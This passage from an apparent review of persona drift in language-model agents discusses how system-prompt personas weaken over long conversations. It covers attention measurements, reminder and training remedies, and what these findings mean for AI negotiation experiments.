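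The researchers then went back through the finished conversation. At each round, they replaced the user's message with a fixed question, such as what the agent does in London as a tourist, and had the agent answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the probability that the answer was in French, according to a language detector. Only the preceding conversation grew from round to round, so a falling score meant the instruction was losing its effect.

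Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations, with pairs of instructions drawn from a set of 100. LLaMA2-chat-70B, now an old model, followed its instructions much less closely by the eighth round. GPT-3.5, also old, did better but still lost about 10%.

The agent also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. An agent told to speak French could gradually take on a joyful tone, because its partner's joyful messages were part of the conversation it was continuing. In a negotiation, a tough agent might likewise start to write like a friendly counterpart. But the test covered languages, answer formats, remembered facts and characters, not offers or concessions.

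### Why an instruction might fade

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it gives the earlier tokens weights, called attention, that add up to 1. Li and colleagues measured the share of attention on the system prompt.

In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention on the prompt stayed almost flat while the agent wrote a message and dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would instead fall smoothly as the text grew. A 200-token prompt would get half the attention when the whole text was 400 tokens long and a tenth at 2,000 tokens.

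Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. In that model, the agent's own text stays close to the prompt in the network's internal representation, while the counterpart's text can take the conversation in new directions. If real models work the same way, the counterpart's messages weaken the prompt's influence more than the agent's own messages do.

The measurements show only that attention and obedience fell together. The researchers then changed the attention directly with a method called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes about 0.32, and the share for everything else falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

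Increasing attention to the prompt made the agent follow its instructions better, which is consistent with fading attention being part of the cause. But the extra attention might have helped even if the cause was something else. The intervention also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, and stronger versions lowered it more.

Repeating the system prompt during the conversation had a similar drawback and also took up space in the model's context. It worked better than split-softmax in the later rounds, though not in the early ones. It is also more practical for most principals, who can add text to a conversation but can't change the attention inside a commercial model.

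### Personas on newer models

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested seven models in December 2025, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, which psychologists can rate on a standard scale. In character, the model described its working day to a neutral partner over 18 turns. At three points, it filled in a questionnaire about itself, still in character, and three models rated the conversation so far without seeing the persona prompt. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

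| Persona and measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona, observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In the observers' scores, the gap between the high persona and no persona shrank from 16.1 to 12.2 points, or by about 24%. The gap for the moderate persona shrank by the same proportion, so both personas kept about three-quarters of their visible effect.

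The fading may have been faster than the table shows, because at each point the observers rated all the turns so far. If their ratings were simple averages, the last six turns alone would have scored about 11.4 for the high persona. But the conversation may also have moved to topics that gave the persona fewer chances to show its symptoms. That would look like drift even if the instruction were still as effective as at the start.

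The size of the change differed a lot between models. The high persona's score fell 5.5 points on GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the moderate persona's score rose 0.3 on Gemini 3 Pro. Vaccaro and Curhan's claim that an assigned style holds steady could therefore be roughly right for one model and wrong for another.

A model without an assigned persona can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether 23 models kept the usual manner of an AI assistant in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither the model's maker nor its use of reasoning predicted how far it drifted.

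*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, found that coding conversations stayed stable, while those about therapy and philosophy drifted most often. It tracked the internal activity of three open models instead of rating their behaviour, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. In a negotiation experiment, the control agent's default behaviour may also drift between the first and last turns, so researchers would have to compare a persona with the control at the same turn.

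### Do reminders help?

In a follow-up, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (September 2026) tested reminders on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. The observers rated each four-turn segment separately, which kept early turns from influencing later scores.

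One kind of reminder repeated the whole persona prompt. Another told the agent in two sentences to remember its persona. In a third condition, a separate model compared the agent's recent behaviour with how it behaved at the start and wrote a short correction. This might tell the agent playing the student to lose track of the conversation more often. The agent saw each message only while writing its next reply.

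The specific correction slowed the drift by 87%, compared with 35–38% for repeating the whole prompt and 22–27% for the short reminder. Reminders on a fixed schedule worked about as well as reminders sent only after the observers detected drift.

The 87% is probably higher than a principal could expect. The model that wrote the corrections received ratings on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success, so its corrections could target what the observers would look for. The condition also combined several changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

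Still, specific corrections are consistent with the earlier evidence that instructions work better when they name an action. In a negotiation, "you have conceded twice in a row, so hold at 55" might work better than "remember that you are tough". This is a guess, because the experiment didn't involve bargaining.

### An agent's description of itself

Vaccaro and Curhan suggest checking an agent's persona by giving it a personality questionnaire, having people rate its behaviour and analysing its messages. The questionnaire alone would not have detected the drift that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found. On average, the high persona described itself in almost the same way at turn 18 as at turn 6, but the observers' ratings fell by a fifth.

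In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves can be a poor guide to their behaviour, even without a long conversation. Besides the agreeable persona described earlier, they gave 12 models a persona with strong self-control. The models then reported more self-control but didn't behave differently in a card game. The player in this game chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.

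Results for the agreeable persona were less uniform. The researchers wrote the persona in three ways, and at least one version showed a statistically significant link with giving in to the user. This effect was weak and inconsistent across the versions, while the effect on the questionnaire was strong in all three.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers predicted their behaviour when they had no assigned persona. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% pointed in the direction psychologists find in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82% of all its links, significant or not, so the gap between answers and behaviour may be smaller for some large models. The study didn't include reasoning models.

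Despite these results, personas can change what an agent does, since they moved prices considerably in the persona game. An instruction to be "cutthroat" and seek the lowest price makes it fairly clear what to offer, while a model told to have self-control must work out how many cards that means. But an agent that still calls itself tough late in a negotiation may already have started to concede, which would show only in its offers.

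### Training instead of reminding

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make personas last by training small open models that played a student, a patient or a partner in casual conversation. Simulated patients tended to recover from depression after a few turns of advice.

A judging model measured consistency in three ways. The main score is the share of lines that fit the persona prompt:

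consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

Here P is the prompt, rₜ is the agent's line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the line fits the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If 13 of 20 lines fit, the score is 0.65. A second score counts the lines that don't contradict anything the agent said earlier. For the third score, the judge answers questions about the persona from the conversation so far and compares the answers with the prompt.

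A model can stay consistent without following its assigned persona. In casual conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.99 for not contradicting itself but only 0.62 for fitting its persona. Similarly, an agent whose principal told it to be cold could be warm from the first line to the last.

The model failed in these ways even though the researchers reminded it of its role before every line. They then trained Llama-8B by having it produce whole dialogues and rewarding each line that the judge found consistent with the prompt. Consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. If the starting scores were those from the first test, the new scores would be about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Consistency also stayed high in dialogues of up to 60 turns.

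The gains partly reflect training towards the judge's own standard, but people who read a small sample of the new dialogues also saw an improvement. *Point of Order* (2025) found a smaller benefit in simulated civic meetings. It measured how well the intended speaker could be identified from each turn, and how much this changed between early and late turns. Fine-tuning (further training) reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080 and improved the result in 12 of 18 comparisons.

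Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may punish justified changes, which negotiators make all the time. A tough seller who holds out at 58 and finally accepts 56 is still tough, but a judge looking for firmness in every line might count the acceptance as a failure. Training on that judge's scores could produce an agent that keeps its assigned style but rarely closes a deal.

### What happens in a negotiation

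*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It used a refund dispute in which the buyer was assigned a high or low level of one Big Five trait and the seller had no persona. The buyer started by demanding a full refund, and the researchers tracked how far that demand fell at each turn.

Highly agreeable buyers gradually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers gave up less than 10% for most of the dialogue. The gap between agreeable and disagreeable buyers therefore grew as the dialogue went on. One would expect it to shrink if both personas had quickly faded into the same default behavior.

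Concessions accumulate, so a gap between two personas' total concessions could remain even after the personas stopped affecting behavior. Suppose an agreeable buyer negotiating a refund gives up 8 points on each of the first five turns and a disagreeable one gives up 1. If both then give up 1 point per turn, they remain 35 points apart, although they now behave identically. To detect drift, researchers would have to compare the size of each new concession.

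The sample was probably small. All the agreement rates in the dispute were 0%, 10% or 20%, which suggests about ten dialogues per condition. Agreeable buyers settled 20% of the time and disagreeable ones never did, a difference of perhaps two deals.

The same experiment compared the dispute with small talk, a joint decision and a conversation that called for empathy. A judging model found the personalities harder to tell apart in the dispute than in small talk. Yet agreeable agents used positive words about twice as often as disagreeable ones, and at the same rate in both settings. Han, Kwon and Gratch see the weaker differences as adaptation to the situation, which people show too. For example, an outgoing person may tell fewer jokes when demanding a refund. Still, the instruction had less effect than expected for a principal who wanted that outgoing manner in the negotiation.

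#### Tough agents near the end

Some evidence suggests that agents told to be tough negotiate more softly than instructed. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested a freight broker's software against carriers with five negotiating personas. Each carrier was either a simple algorithm or a language model prompted to behave the same way. The "hardliner" was supposed to concede little and walk away at round 8.

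The personas ranked in the same order with language models as with the algorithms. Cooperative carriers made the most deals and made them fastest, while hardliners and carriers that relied on an extreme opening offer made the fewest. However, language models in these two tough roles agreed more often than the algorithms did, and the broker saved more money against them. The study suggests the models sometimes ignored their walk-away points.

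Staying past round 8 would be a failure late in the talks, but the deal rates can't show whether the agents softened over time or were too soft from the start. The hardliner's rules also allowed concessions of up to 8% per round in late rounds, compared with 1% early on, so a hardliner that concedes more near the end may be following its instructions exactly.

Softening is hard to interpret in other experiments for similar reasons. Cosentino and colleagues sent their agents instructions at every turn, which changed with the stage of the talks. Turns 6 to 15 were for active bargaining, turns 16 to 30 for convergence, and the final round began at turn 31. If a tough agent softened after turn 16, the change in instructions could be the reason. The repeated instructions might also act as reminders and reduce drift.

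Models also pace their concessions differently by default. *LLM Rationalis?* found that when agents could exchange offers but not messages, people scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on an index of rigidity, a GPT-4o-mini seller scored 0.71, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04. A persona that seems to break down on GPT-4.1-mini might therefore never have been strong enough to overcome the model's tendency to concede early.

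#### The influence of the other side

Vaccaro and Curhan's claim that the counterpart affects AI agents less than it affects people has also not been tested directly in bargaining. In Sun and colleagues' avatar experiment, GPT-4o asked for less when its opponent looked aggressive, but asking for less from someone who looks likely to refuse may be good strategy rather than a loss of persona.

Disagreement might make personas less stable. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Baltaji and colleagues (2024) found that instructions encouraging debate increased instability when several agents talked to each other. Negotiation is more like debate than like a chat about a working day, but a negotiator may change a price just to close a deal, without having been persuaded of anything.

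A cleaner test would use a scripted counterpart that makes the same offers in every run but writes with hostility in half of them and kindness in the other half. If a warm agent's messages and offers were the same in both halves, Vaccaro and Curhan would be right about that agent. Repeating the persona prompt halfway through some runs would show whether its effect had weakened by then.

### Most bargaining experiments are short

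| Study | Setting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Buying and selling game | At most 10 turns |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Chair sale | 10.4 messages on average |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Rental contract | 19.9 messages on average |
| Li and colleagues | General conversation | 16 messages |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Talk about a working day | 18 turns |
| Leins and colleagues | Talk about a school day | 28 turns |
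| Abdulhai and colleagues | Tutoring, counselling and casual talk | 10 to 60 turns |

The persona game lasted at most ten turns, so the results of Jeon and colleagues mostly show how a persona affects a model soon after the prompt. The average chair negotiation in the MIT competition had about ten messages of roughly 35 words each, or some 360 words. Some entrants' prompts may well have been longer than the negotiation that followed. The rental talks were long enough for some drift from the assigned style, at least in models like those that Li and colleagues tested.

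One could check whether warm agents stayed warm by comparing the number of questions and expressions of thanks in the first five and last five messages of the rental talks in Vaccaro and colleagues' transcripts.

Until someone does this, the effects of personas in short games may be a poor guide to a supplier negotiation that runs to a hundred messages. A tough prompt might affect the opening offer as much as it does in short games but have less influence on later concessions. In a negotiation over one price, the effect on the opening offer could still change the result, because first offers predicted final prices well in several of the experiments.

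### Repeated runs, new wording and other models

A persona can also vary from one conversation to the next. In a separate experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran each persona prompt 50 times on each of the seven models, asking each time for one account of a working day. Differences between personas accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the observers' ratings, differences between models for 2.6% and differences in wording for 0.6%. Most of the rest, 7.2%, came from differences between runs with the same model and prompt.

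The personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and such a large contrast makes other variation look small, so these figures are less reassuring than they seem. The low, moderate and high personas scored 0.35, 15.6 and 20.0 on average, so the step from low to moderate was more than three times the step from moderate to high. The three descriptions may not have been equally far apart, but the result illustrates Vaccaro and Curhan's warning about equal steps.

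The ratings for the two stronger personas overlapped considerably. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen moderate account would outscore a randomly chosen high one about 17% of the time. A principal who compares "firm" with "very firm" from one negotiation each could therefore get the order wrong.

The prompt's wording also mattered more at this finer level. One version used words to describe how often symptoms occurred, and another rated them on a seven-point scale. The moderate and high personas scored 17.6 and 19.9 with words, and 13.4 and 20.7 with numbers, so the gap was about three times as large with numbers. If the same holds for warmth, Vaccaro and Curhan's idea of setting it to a number such as 50 might separate neighbouring levels better than adjectives do. The effect of the numerical prompts also faded less over 18 turns. The high persona's score fell by 2.7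 points with numbers, compared with 4.0 with words.

Changing the model could matter more than changing the persona's level. The moderate persona scored 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.6 on GPT 5.1, and the latter was higher than the high persona's 16.5 on Llama 3.3 70B. In the persona game, too, the same prompts moved prices much further on some models than on others. A principal who switches models may therefore get a noticeably softer or tougher agent from the same prompt.
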